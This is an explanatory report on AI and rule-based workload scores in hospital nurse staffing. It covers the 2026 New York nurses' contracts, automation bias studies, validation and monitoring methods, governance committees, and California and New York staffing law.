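Contracts that ended the 2026 nurses' strike in New York City go further in some respects. Nearly 15,000 nurses at three hospital systems walked out on January 12. Nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified their contracts on February 11, and nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian ratified theirs ten days later. Gothamist, a New York news site, obtained Montefiore's tentative agreement and a union fact sheet on Mount Sinai's. *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital* (Schreiber, 2026) quotes from the NewYork-Presbyterian contract. It was published by the World Socialist Web Site, which opposed the settlement.

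| Hospital | Provision on AI | Limit when a workload score is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Montefiore | Staff may use clinical judgment to override patient care decisions supplied by AI or machine learning | A staffing number may not count as a patient care decision |
| Mount Sinai | AI will support nurses, and the hospital will notify the union before introducing technology that affects their practice | Notice alone does not let nurses correct a score |
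| NewYork-Presbyterian | A nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation may use clinical judgment | Judgment does not supply another nurse |

NewYork-Presbyterian's contract also covers job losses. If AI directly reduces the number of employees, management and the union "will meet and discuss, in good faith" how to avoid this. Schreiber objects that the clause does not protect any jobs.

A contract clause limited to AI may not cover a workload score that adds up points under fixed rules. A dispute at Montefiore shows how the definition of AI can matter. The hospital laid off 12 nurses who prepared cases for insurance coverage. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), a union official called the layoffs a violation of the new contract. The hospital called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork.

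One nurse said management had told staff the product was not AI, according to Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*. The vendor calls it an AI platform on its website, Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* reports. A contract could avoid this argument by covering any software that calculates acuity, assignments or staffing, whether or not it uses AI.

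Nurse-to-patient ratios are easier to enforce because an arbitrator can count nurses and patients without judging a score. Montefiore and Mount Sinai kept their existing language on enforcing ratios, according to Healthbeat's *Nurses’ union, Mount Sinai and Montefiore reach tentative agreement to end strike* (2026).

Even so, enforcement can be slow. In February 2026, the union said an arbitrator had awarded nearly $400,000 to nurses at a NewYork-Presbyterian children's hospital for working short-staffed in 2023 and 2024. The hospital called safe staffing a constant priority and said it had recruited hundreds of nurses since 2023 (Marcelo and Peltz, 2026, *New York nurses union wins 12% raise, AI safeguards*). Schreiber reports that the hospital appealed and would not pay while the appeal was pending. The new contract schedules regular arbitration to settle staffing disputes faster.

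Nurses elsewhere have also bargained over AI. Nurses at Mission Hospital in North Carolina added protective language in 2024, according to Healthcare Brew. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI guardrails in 2026, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

### Fear of overriding and reporting

A nurse may have every form she needs and still not use them because she expects trouble. In the Black Book Research survey of August 2026, where only 38 percent of nurses felt safe overriding AI, 33 percent were also less willing to report a near miss. TechTarget reports several other results that may help explain this reluctance:

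- 58 percent spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff.
- 57 percent had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions.
- 56 percent said managers treat AI output as objective even when it lacks context.
- 51 percent said their employers use data from AI in performance reviews or coaching.

Black Book, a market research firm, polled only 202 nurses about AI in general, and TechTarget does not report how the firm chose them.

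Estimates of how many nurses use AI can vary widely with a survey's sample and wording. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, published by the website Nurse.org in 2026, reports that 25 percent of nurses had personally used AI tools at work in the past 30 days, while 77 percent in the Black Book poll used AI within health records and decision support. Nurse.org also found that only 22 percent trusted AI tools to support safe care, and that 60 percent of those with exposure to AI said their employer had not trained them adequately. A nurse without training may not know that she is allowed to override a score, or how.

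In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees from retaliation when they act together over working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The Act excludes supervisors, and in 2006 the National Labor Relations Board decided that permanent charge nurses at a Michigan hospital were supervisors because they assigned nurses to patients. A charge nurse who passes on other nurses' complaints may therefore have less protection under this law than those nurses do.

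Some states give staff additional legal protection. California bars hospitals from punishing staff who complain about the quality of care. If punishment follows within 120 days of the complaint, the law presumes it is retaliation, though the hospital can rebut this. In Texas, a nurse who believes in good faith that an assignment would violate her duty to a patient can invoke "safe harbor" when she receives the assignment. A peer review committee then examines it, and the law protects her from retaliation and from losing her license for accepting the assignment.

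Most of these protections help only after a nurse has suffered retaliation. She may need a lawyer and months to get her job back. A hospital can reduce the fear of retaliation more directly by keeping override data out of performance reviews and thanking nurses who report errors in a tool.

### How clinicians perform when software is wrong

All these routes depend on a nurse noticing that the score is wrong. Experiments show that clinicians often miss software errors, even when they have the information to catch them.

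*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports a study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses at Ohio State University. Participants reviewed ten historical cases as if they were monitoring the patients remotely, and judged how likely each patient was to need urgent care. They used three AI tools that offered different combinations of recommendations and explanations.

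*Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, a summary from the nurse leaders' organization AONL, reports that accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50 to 60 percent and inaccurate ones made it much worse. Both effects occurred with all three tools, so adding explanations was not enough to protect participants from a wrong prediction.

About 97 percent of the participants were students, and none could look at the patient or ask a question. Experienced bedside nurses might do better. But the participants also worked without some of the pressures of a real ward, such as other patients to care for or a manager telling them to follow the software.

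Experience helps but does not solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
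|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The experiment simulated the AI and its errors, so the results do not measure how often a real product would lead radiologists to make mistakes.

Results from practice can be less alarming. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labeled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians caught most of the errors but accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners, which carry risks.

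Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. A low score is most likely to cause the second error, because it gives a nurse no reason to check on the patient. The paper also reports that high workload and time pressure make automation bias more likely, and that no method reliably removes it. If a low workload score leaves a unit short of nurses, the remaining nurses may be less likely to notice other scores that are too low.

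None of these experiments tested a workload score. A nurse may be harder to mislead about workload than about a diagnosis, because she can see that the irrigation takes longer than the tool allows. A manager in the staffing office, who sees the score but not the patient, may defer to it more.

### Whether a human decision-maker is a sufficient safeguard

Kaiser, Keck and HCA all respond to criticism of their software partly by saying that people make the final decisions. There is a reasonable argument for this. A low score does no harm until somebody acts on it, and a nurse can consider things the software has no data on, as Hart did when he saw the dialysis catheter. A nurse can also correct a score during the same shift, while an investigation of the tool might take months. Hospitals already rely on nurses' judgment for many decisions that are at least as serious.

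The objection is that a nurse can act as a safeguard only if she has enough time, information and authority. In the invented case, she is busy because the unit is short-staffed. She knows how much work the irrigation takes, but not whether the tool left it out or gave it too few points. She can raise the patient's level, but someone else decides whether to send another nurse. That person also counts as a human decision-maker, but may have little information besides the score.

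Castillo adds that AI companies and hospitals use the right to override as a reason to hold clinicians liable for harm, while limiting how well clinicians can understand the software. She still wants nurses to have a legal right to override AI, but calls that right insufficient without a right to bargain over whether and how hospitals use AI. The American Nurses Association also lists unclear accountability and liability among the risks of AI. Under the NAVIGATE-AI framework, hospitals would ensure that nurses are not solely responsible for faults in a system.

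The objection is strongest when a tool makes the same mistake every day. Suppose the invented hospital rounds to the nearest whole number, so nurses must correct at least five of the six low scores to get a fifth nurse. If they have an independent 80 percent chance of correcting each score in time, they will correct at least five on only 66 percent of shifts. On the other third, the unit will be a nurse short even though most of the scores are right. If the chance of correcting each score falls to 50 percent because nurses are busy or afraid to override, the fifth nurse will come on only 11 percent of shifts. If the rule for irrigation caused all six errors, correcting it would bring the fifth nurse every time without any overrides.

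## Testing a tool before and after it goes live

Local validation, which means testing a tool on a hospital's own patients and charting habits, lets the hospital look for faulty scoring rules before nurses have to work around them. Most published guidance on such tests concerns clinical AI rather than workload scores, but the same steps suit both. The hospital defines what the score should measure, chooses a reference standard, tests the tool on past records and then runs it beside current practice without acting on its scores. It compares the results by unit, shift and patient group, using limits it set in advance. If the tool passes, the hospital introduces it in stages and keeps monitoring it.

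### Defining the score and choosing a reference standard

A definition of acuity should be specific enough that two people would measure the same thing. "Hours of registered nurse care this patient will need between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m." can be tested, but "how demanding the patient is" is too vague.

The definition must also specify which work counts. Hellín Gil, Roldán Valcárcel and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of a Nursing Workload Measurement Scale*, tested a scale that covers four nursing functions: patient care, teaching, management and research. They used focus groups, interviews, an expert committee and a pilot, then applied the scale on medical and surgical units at four hospitals. If a hospital leaves teaching out of its definition, later tests will not detect that a tool gives no points for it.

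The review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* recommends requiring a clear clinical action for each output before a tool is deployed. For a workload score, that action determines what to test. If charge nurses use the score only to divide patients among the nurses on duty, it mainly has to show which patients need more care. If managers use it to set the number of nurses, its estimate of nursing hours also has to be accurate.

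The hospital should also write down which errors it will not accept and when staff should not use the tool, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* advises for clinical AI. For example, a workload tool might automatically fail the test if it gives its lowest level to a patient who needs constant observation.

Nurses' estimates of the hours of care each patient needs are the most practical reference standard, and timed observation of a smaller sample can check them. Because the score could influence their answers, nurses should give their estimates without seeing it, as in the Oregon study by Womack and colleagues.

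The choice of patients matters too. In Kaiser Permanente's 2024 yearly check of Epic's tool, nurses on four units each validated three patients per shift from their own assignments, and intensive care nurses validated two. They chose a mix of low, medium and high acuity, which ensures that the check includes high-need patients, but a busy nurse may choose those who are easiest to rate. Picking patients at random within each level would avoid this. Kaiser's description of the check includes no results.

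### Testing on past records

An analyst can first test the tool on past records, without affecting anyone's care, by comparing the scores it would have given with the ratings nurses made at the time. The records have to come from the hospital that will use the tool. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* attributes most failures of predictive performance in health care AI to differences between the patients a tool was evaluated on and those it is used on. Differences in charting can also make a tool less accurate. If nurses at the vendor's test hospital charted every repositioning and nurses at the new hospital chart it once a shift, the tool will score the same care lower.

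An analyst testing the tool on past records should use only the entries that were in the chart when the staffing office made its decision. Suppose a nurse gave care at 11 p.m. and charted it at 3 a.m. A test that sorts entries by time of care would include this one in the 1 a.m. score, before it was in the chart. The tool would then look more accurate than it could be in practice. The analyst can prevent this by sorting entries by the time staff made them.

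### Running the tool without acting on it

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as testing a tool in its intended setting without affecting patient care or the institution's operations. The tool produces scores from live records, but nobody uses the scores. According to *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025), a silent trial also lets a hospital choose thresholds and test how the tool fits into staff's work. A British lung cancer project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* hid the AI's output from radiologists and used the results to choose the AI's settings.

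In a silent trial of a workload score, the hospital would record how many nurses the tool estimated were needed, how many the charge nurse requested and how many worked. Suppose that over 100 night shifts, the tool's estimate is lower than the charge nurse's request on 40 and higher on 10. Either the tool tends to score too low or the charge nurses tend to request too many nurses. Estimates for individual patients and reports of missed care would help the hospital decide which.

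The trial also exposes problems that are easy to miss in past records, such as a slow data feed. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends keeping the model unchanged during this phase and measuring delays, missing data and how often the model cannot handle a patient. That advice concerns heart drugs, but all three problems could lower a workload score.

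A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the scores, or whether nurses will chart differently once charting affects staffing. Methods also vary between trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, notes that silent evaluation in health care has no formal guidance, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* quotes a co-author of the silent-trials review who wants international guidelines. Until such guidelines exist, a hospital should at least set the trial's length in advance and include nights, weekends and a busy season.

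### Comparing units, shifts and patient groups

*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how UC Davis Health tested a model that selects patients for extra help from care managers. The team compared predicted with actual unplanned hospital admissions and emergency visits by race and ethnicity, gender and location. A workload tool needs a similar comparison for patients whose care may leave few chart entries, such as those who have dementia or need an interpreter.

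A hospital needs to check more patients in small groups than it might expect. If it checks *n* patients and finds no underestimates, the true rate of underestimates could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 percent confidence. If it checks 30 patients with dementia and finds none, for example, the true rate could still be 10 percent. To rule out a rate above 3 percent, it would need to check about 100 patients and find no underestimates.

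Missing answers can also distort the comparison. In the Swiss study by Ketzer and colleagues, nurses skipped 23 percent of workload ratings on morning shifts and 32 percent on night shifts. The share of missing ratings ranged from about 17 to 48 percent across units. A hospital should report the response rate for each unit and shift, because the nurses who do not answer may be the busiest.

### Limits for underestimates and overestimates

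A hospital-wide total can be exactly right even when the unit with the sickest patients is short of nurses. The columns in this invented example show nursing hours per day.

| Unit | Hours needed | Hours by the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical high care | 192 | 168 | −24 |
| General medicine | 120 | 132 | +12 |
| Rehabilitation | 108 | 120 | +12 |
| Whole hospital | 420 | 420 | 0 |

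With 12-hour shifts, surgical high care is one nurse short both day and night. The other two units have enough extra hours to cover the shortage, but their nurses may not have the training for high care, and the tool gives managers no reason to move them.

The average error hides the problem because it subtracts one kind of error from the other:

average error = (total overestimate − total underestimate) ÷ number of scores

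Ignoring the plus and minus signs keeps the errors from canceling, but it combines underestimates with overestimates. A hospital should report how many scores were too low and by how many hours, and do the same for scores that were too high.

The hospital can set the limits based on how errors affect staffing. On a unit with 20 patients and 12-hour shifts, an average underestimate of 18 minutes per patient adds up to six hours, or half of one nurse's shift. If the number of nurses before rounding is equally likely to fall anywhere between two whole numbers, this error will leave the unit one nurse short on half of its shifts. The hospital might therefore require an average underestimate of less than 9 minutes per patient on every unit, which would keep such shortages to no more than a quarter of shifts.

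The limit for overestimates can be looser than the limit for underestimates where overestimates mainly cost money, since an underestimate can leave patients without care. But overestimates still need a limit, because a tool tested only for underestimates can pass by scoring everyone too high.

### Going live in stages

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends following the silent trial with studies in which clinicians see the output, so that researchers can examine overrides, automation bias and unexpected effects on work. A hospital could start on two units and keep the old staffing level as a minimum, so that the tool could raise staffing but not cut it. This gives up any savings at first, but it protects patients while staff learn how the scores work in practice.

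If the hospital introduces the tool on other units in random order, the units still waiting for it provide a comparison. If missed care rises in both groups during a flu outbreak, the tool probably has little to do with it. A rise only on the units using the tool would be a reason to stop before the next stage.

### UCLA Health's yearly check

UCLA Health introduced its workload tool in 2021 and has collected about 15,000 nurse surveys in yearly checks since then. In early 2024, nurses completed a digital survey for each of their patients. They ranked the patients from most to least difficult that day and reported the tool's scores, so the project team could see whether the scores put the patients in the same order.

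| Units | Surveys | Mismatches | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical-surgical and pediatric | 1,210 | 140 | 11.6% |
| Intensive care, including newborns and children | 209 | 29 | 13.9% |
| Perinatal | 48 | 5 | 10.4% |

All three groups exceeded UCLA's internal benchmark of an 80 percent match. If the surveys are independent, the standard error of the mismatch rate for the medical-surgical and pediatric units is √(0.116 × 0.884 ÷ 1,210), or about 0.9 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 13 percent.

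The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each nurse could complete several surveys and one nurse's answers tend to be similar. If each nurse completes *m* surveys, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ measures that similarity from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Ketzer and colleagues found a ρ of 0.31 for Swiss nurses' workload ratings. With that value and four surveys per nurse, the interval would be about 9 to 14 percent.

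For the first time, UCLA asked volunteers to investigate the mismatches, and 26 nurses trained for the task and examined patients' charts. The committee sent out all 174 mismatches. Clinical nurses returned 77 reviews and charge nurses returned 35, so at least 62 mismatches received no completed review. The reviewers found several causes:

- late or missing documentation
- medications or transfusions that were already complete
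- no documentation of psychosocial care or care management
- patients who had been admitted, transferred or discharged

UCLA does not report how often each cause occurred or how many scores were too low. Missing documentation would usually lower a score, but a completed transfusion could make it too high or too low, because the tool might still count work that is over or might drop the points while the nurse still remembers the work. Anywhere from none to all of the 140 mismatches on medical-surgical and pediatric units could therefore be underestimates.

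Rankings make it hard to tell whether the tool scored a patient too high or too low. If a nurse ranks Ms. Lee above Mr. Ortiz and the tool reverses them, Ms. Lee's score may be too low or Mr. Ortiz's too high. The match rate, like the correlations in the Oregon study, would also stay the same if the tool halved every patient's score. The check is therefore better evidence that the score helps charge nurses divide patients among nurses than that the score gives the right number of nurses.

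Two features of the check may also have raised the match rate. Nurses reported the scores themselves, so they may have seen the scores before ranking their patients. An intensive care nurse with two patients would also rank them in the same order as random scores half the time.

The match rate fell from 98 percent after the first year to just under 90 percent in 2024. Ida Anderson, a nursing director at UCLA, thinks nurses have noticed more things they need to document. The tool may also have become less accurate. UCLA could check by running the first year's charts through the current version and comparing the results with that year's rankings.

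Anderson thinks finding the mismatches matters more than the match rate, and the chart reviews have given her team specific problems to fix. The survey would be even more useful if respondents said whether each score was too low, about right or too high, and by how many minutes.

### Monitoring between yearly checks

A tool can become less accurate after a software upgrade, a change in charting or the arrival of a new kind of patient. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found that 16 of 19 governance frameworks emphasize maintenance and monitoring. Bedside staff cannot do all of this monitoring themselves because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge calibration across a population.

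Hospitals already collect some of the data they need, though each kind can mislead.

| Data | What to calculate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Scores raised and lowered per 100 patients, by unit and reason | Busy nurses may not record them |
| Missed care | How often nurses miss care when staffing meets the tool's target | Missed care has other causes, such as inexperienced staff |
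| Incident reports | Cases where a reviewer finds that the score was too low | There are too few to estimate an error rate |

A hospital learns the most from missed care when it compares shifts that met the tool's staffing target with shifts that fell short. If nurses miss care on 12 percent of shifts that met the target and 13 percent of those that did not, meeting the target made almost no difference, so the target may be too low. The hospital could not see this from the combined rate of about one shift in eight.

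Overrides show only the errors that staff noticed and had time to correct. To estimate the rest, a hospital can check a random sample of the scores that nobody changed. Suppose nurses raise 30 of 1,000 scores, and a check of 100 of the unchanged scores finds eight that were too low. About 78 of the 970 unchanged scores were probably too low, so nurses caught fewer than three in ten of the underestimates.

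The hospital should review all these figures by unit. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may stay accurate overall while it gets worse for one hospital or patient group.

### Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's monthly comparison

Children's Hospital of Philadelphia budgets 20 nursing hours per patient per day for its neonatal, cardiac and pediatric intensive care units and compares actual hours with the budget every month, Becker's Hospital Review reports. The hospital recently standardized that figure after noticing that the three units had different budgets even though their patients had similarly high acuity.

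If a unit with a budget of 20 hours runs at 22, nurse leaders record a reason, such as sicker patients, a surge in trauma cases or many new nurses who need support. Running below budget is the greater concern, and the hospital has a pool of about 200 staff who can fill gaps without waiting for the next budget. By contrast, in the productivity report at Northern Light Health, a large surplus of hours counts as costly overstaffing.

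The monthly comparison can reveal a shortage long before an annual budget review, but it cannot show that the budget is too small. A hospital can check whether the budget is large enough by asking nurses to estimate how much care a random sample of patients needs.

Philadelphia's experience during the COVID-19 pandemic shows why hours alone are not enough. With few child patients, hospital leaders cut roles such as safety specialists and preceptors, who train new nurses. The hospital restored the roles after its data showed that staff felt less comfortable and the quality of practice had slipped.

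### Retraining a tool on the staffing it set

Once a hospital staffs by a score, the hours nurses work no longer provide an independent test of it. In the invented 20-patient unit, patients need 55.2 hours of care and the tool estimates 48. Suppose nurses deliver as much of the needed care as staffing allows. If *c* is how closely the hospital follows the tool, from 0 for not at all to 1 for exactly, then:

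recorded hours = *c* × score + (1 − *c*) × need

The difference between the recorded hours and the score is therefore only (1 − *c*) times the true error. If the hospital ignores the tool, the records show the full underestimate of 7.2 hours. If it staffs halfway between the score and the true need, they show 3.6 hours. If it follows the tool exactly, the records show no error, and a model retrained on them will treat 48 hours as correct.

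Early warning scores have a similar problem, because a patient whom an alert helped save counts as one who did not deteriorate. A model retrained on many such records may learn to associate the abnormal vital signs that triggered the alerts with low risk, and give the next patient who has them a lower score.

The hospital can test each new version against data that the tool did not influence, such as timed observations on well-staffed shifts or estimates from nurses who have not seen the score. It can also assign an extra nurse on a few randomly chosen shifts and record whether nurses complete care they would otherwise have left undone. If they consistently do, the tool's staffing target was too low.

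### When to correct or withdraw a tool

A hospital should decide before launch which findings it will act on, since it may be reluctant to give up a tool after paying for it and training staff. The limits in this table are examples, and each hospital would need to set its own.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Nurses give the same reason for five overrides on one unit in a month | An analyst checks the scoring rule within a week |
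| A unit's scores average 9 minutes or more too low per patient | The unit adds the missing hours by hand until a corrected version passes |
| The data feed fails or an upgrade changes how nurses chart | Staff return to the previous method from the next shift |
| A score that was too low contributes to serious harm | The hospital suspends the tool for similar patients while it investigates |
| Two corrections fail to bring the scores within the limits | The hospital withdraws the tool |

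Suspending a tool works only if staff have something to replace it with. Charge nurses need to stay in practice with the previous method, and the hospital needs to be able to restore an earlier software version. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends being able to suspend a system or roll it back, and documenting approval for every update. A corrected version should go through the earlier tests again, because a change that adds points for one kind of care can distort other patients' scores.

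Withdrawing a tool can also do harm if the previous method was worse. A hospital that goes back to a fixed number of nurses per patient may lose extra staff for its neediest patients, so it should measure the old method's errors during the silent trial. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, studies often describe the need for a way to retire models, but there is little direct evidence of how organizations do it.

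### How many US hospitals test their models

The latest published national figures on local testing are from 2024. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analyzed an American Hospital Association survey in which 71 percent of hospitals reported using predictive AI within their EHR. Those hospitals were also asked how many of their models had been evaluated with data from the hospital or its health system.

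| Type of test | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models rose from 63 to 71 percent for accuracy and from 44 to 57 percent for bias. Very few hospitals said they had tested none of their models. Many more said they did not know, even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT.

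Only 41 percent of independent hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76 percent of hospitals that belong to a larger system. For bias, the shares were 31 and 62 percent. Part of the difference may come from the question, since a hospital in a system could count a test that used another hospital's patients.

These figures probably overstate how well hospitals test their models. About half of the hospitals responded, and the survey did not ask whether the models passed or whether their errors were mostly in one direction. A hospital could report an evaluation for accuracy whether it calculated one model's sensitivity once or checks it every month.

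Hospitals may pay less attention to tools they regard as administrative. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that researchers who studied the 2023 survey suspected a "misperception" that such tools carry less risk than clinical ones. They also found that local testing was more common at hospitals that developed their own models, probably because developing and testing a model require similar expertise. Many hospitals get their workload scores from a vendor.

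The 2025 questionnaire (AHA, 2025) again covered local testing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses the responses to report 69 percent adoption of predictive AI, but does not report the testing results. Neither year's list of uses includes nurse staffing or workload scores. The closest option is scheduling, with missed appointments as an example, so the survey cannot show how many hospitals have tested a workload score on their own patients.

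## Hospital committees that govern acuity tools

A hospital can leave a scoring rule in place despite good evidence that it is wrong because nobody has clear authority to change it. Up to four committees may share responsibility for an acuity tool. A staffing committee plans how many nurses each unit should have, and a classification review committee checks whether the patient classification system measures patients' needs accurately. An AI governance committee oversees software, and a quality and safety committee examines harm to patients. Some hospitals combine these committees, and others lack one or more.

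| Committee | Members | Information | Powers | Can it stop a tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing (New York law) | At least half frontline staff, the rest managers | Patient numbers, acuity, complaints, quality data | Agrees the yearly staffing plan | No stated power, but it can agree not to base the plan on a score |
| Classification review (California rules) | At least half nurses who provide direct care | Evidence on the system's accuracy, comments from staff | Can find errors that the hospital must correct within 30 days | No stated power |
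| AI governance (national guidance) | Chosen by the hospital | Vendors' tests, local monitoring, reports of errors | Set by the hospital | Only if hospital policy allows it |
| Quality and safety | Chosen by the hospital | Incident reports, other committees' findings | Usually investigates and recommends | Only if hospital policy allows it |

### California's yearly review

California regulates the classification system itself as well as the number of nurses. California Code of Regulations' *Patient Classification System* lists six things the system must include:

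- a method to predict each patient's nursing needs
- a method to validate how much care each category of patient needs, on every unit and shift
- a way to identify trends in the care delivered by each unit, shift and level of staff
- a way to test the accuracy of that validation at least once a year, or more often if the patients or staff mix change
- a method to allocate staff according to those needs
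- a way to check the system's reliability on every unit and shift

The validation tests whether acuity scores match the care patients need. Comparing scores only with the hours nurses worked does not test this, because those hours reflect the care patients received.

The California Department of Public Health's 2016 guide for inspectors, *General Acute Care Hospital Relicensing Survey Regulations with Survey Procedures*, includes the staffing rule that goes with this definition. The classification system, which determines when a unit needs more staff than the minimum ratio, must reflect a registered nurse's assessment of each patient. For every shift, a hospital records how many staff the system required, how many worked and the difference.

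These records cannot show that a score is too low. In the hypothetical unit from earlier sections, 20 patients need five nurses, but the tool calculates four. California requires one nurse for every five patients in medical-surgical units, so four nurses meet the legal minimum. The shift record shows four nurses required and four working, so an inspector who checked both the ratio and the record would find nothing wrong.

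The head of nursing appoints a committee to review each year whether the acuity system measures patients' needs accurately. At least half of the members must be registered nurses who provide direct care. If the review shows that the system needs adjusting, the hospital has 30 days to do it. The hospital must also give all interested staff a way to comment on the system, so a nurse who thinks it undercounts bladder irrigation can raise the problem without sitting on the committee.

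The rule leaves a hospital considerable control. Management chooses which bedside nurses serve on the committee. The rule does not specify how the committee votes, so an even split between nurses and managers could end in a tie. It sets no limit on how inaccurate the scores may be. Thirty days may be too short to get a vendor to change its software. If so, the hospital could add the missing hours by hand.

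Laguna Honda Hospital (2023), in San Francisco, has a policy with a stricter deadline, which requires any adjustment its committee recommends for accuracy to take effect within 30 days. This leaves managers less room to argue that a change is unnecessary. The committee also reports quarterly to a quality and safety meeting, so evidence of a faulty score can reach people who investigate harm.

These rules are relevant to the disputes at Kaiser and Keck because if a California hospital uses Epic's or Clairvia's scores in its classification system, a committee that includes bedside nurses must review those scores every year. The committee's findings on irrigation, chemotherapy or admissions would be better evidence than either side's public statements, but the staffing rule does not require hospitals to publish those findings.

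Inspectors do not necessarily examine the classification system. The state's guide says they "may decide to review" it when staffing issues arise. The California Hospital Association's *FAQs for Hospitals Facing Critical Staffing Shortages* (2022) is firmer, saying that the state assesses both staffing ratios and the classification system.

California has since increased the penalties for breaking the ratios. Holland & Knight's *California Enacts Mandatory Nurse-to-Patient Staffing Ratios For Acute Psychiatric Hospitals* reports that a law in force since January 31, 2026, also treats each day of noncompliance as a separate violation. Hospitals therefore have a stronger reason to meet the ratio, but one that staffs exactly at the ratio because its acuity scores are low has not broken it.

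The version of the staffing rule that took effect in January 2004 remained in force, although the rule may appear marked "Repealed". According to the California Code of Regulations' *Nursing Service Staff*, only emergency amendments from 2004 and 2005 lapsed.

### Staffing committees in New York

New York law gives frontline staff a formal vote on staffing levels but covers the tools that estimate need in much less detail. *Clinical staffing committees and disclosure of nursing quality indicators* (New York State Senate, 2021) requires every general hospital to have a clinical staffing committee, with nurses and other frontline staff making up at least half of its members. Their union contract determines how they are chosen, or their peers select them if there is no contract. Management's members must include the chief financial officer and chief nursing officer, or people they designate.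 Staff attend during paid working time, and the hospital may not retaliate against them for committee work.

Each side has one vote, however many members it has. If both agree on a plan, the hospital must adopt it. If they disagree, the chief executive decides and must explain the decision in writing, with both sides' proposals attached. The hospital submits the plan to the state, which publishes it. The chief executive cannot use this power to drop staffing terms already in a union contract.

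Acuity is one of 16 factors the committee must consider, along with patient turnover, staff experience and the hospital's finances. The law does not require the committee to test the tool that measures acuity. The committee must review the plan twice a year against patients' needs and quality data, which gives frontline members a chance to ask for evidence. The law also provides for public disclosure of how hospitals determine staffing and patients' needs, under rules set by the health commissioner.

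A committee could strengthen its position by writing the score into the plan. Suppose the plan says that a unit gets a fifth nurse whenever patients need more than 50 hours of care on a shift, and that nurses' estimates prevail if the tool fails its accuracy check. Refusing to follow those terms would then be grounds for a complaint that the hospital had violated the plan. If the plan sets only a fixed number of nurses per patient, a shift can comply with it even when patients need much more care than usual. Management would have to agree to the stronger wording, or the chief executive would have to choose it.

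Staff take complaints about the staffing plan to the committee first. The committee can dismiss a complaint only if both sides vote to do so, and the state must investigate complaints that remain unresolved. If the state finds a violation, the hospital has 45 days to submit a corrective plan. Under this procedure, the state may impose a civil penalty only if the hospital fails to submit that plan or carry it out, so a hospital that breaks the staffing plan can avoid a penalty by correcting the problem.

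The hospital cannot excuse a foreseeable shortage, such as one caused by normal vacations and sick leave. But this protection depends on how many nurses the plan requires. If a low acuity score has already reduced that number, a shift that meets the plan can still leave patients without enough care.

### Enforcement in New York and laws in other states

Early in enforcement, New York regulators received almost 8,000 new understaffing complaints in one week, on top of more than 650 already waiting, according to the trade publication HealthExec. The regulators had issued only 11 citations by then. A union campaign drove the increase, so the number of complaints partly reflects how well staff organized.

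The number of cited hospitals rose from 18 in mid-March 2024 to 25, according to *25 New York hospitals have been cited for staffing violations* in Becker's Hospital Review. That is about 14 percent of the roughly 185 hospitals in HealthExec's count. The number of cited hospitals does not measure how many were understaffed, because regulators had not necessarily investigated every complaint.

In July 2024, the New York State Department of Health (2024) issued a statement of deficiencies to NewYork-Presbyterian, citing the committee's duty to respond to complaints and the hospital's duty to follow its staffing plan. Albany Medical Center settled with the state. Its chief executive said in Becker's Hospital Review's *New York hospital settles with state over staffing law* that the hospital had worked with its staffing committee on a revised plan, which the department received favorably. Enforcement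 can therefore lead a hospital to change its plan, though approval of a plan does not prove that later shifts had enough nurses.

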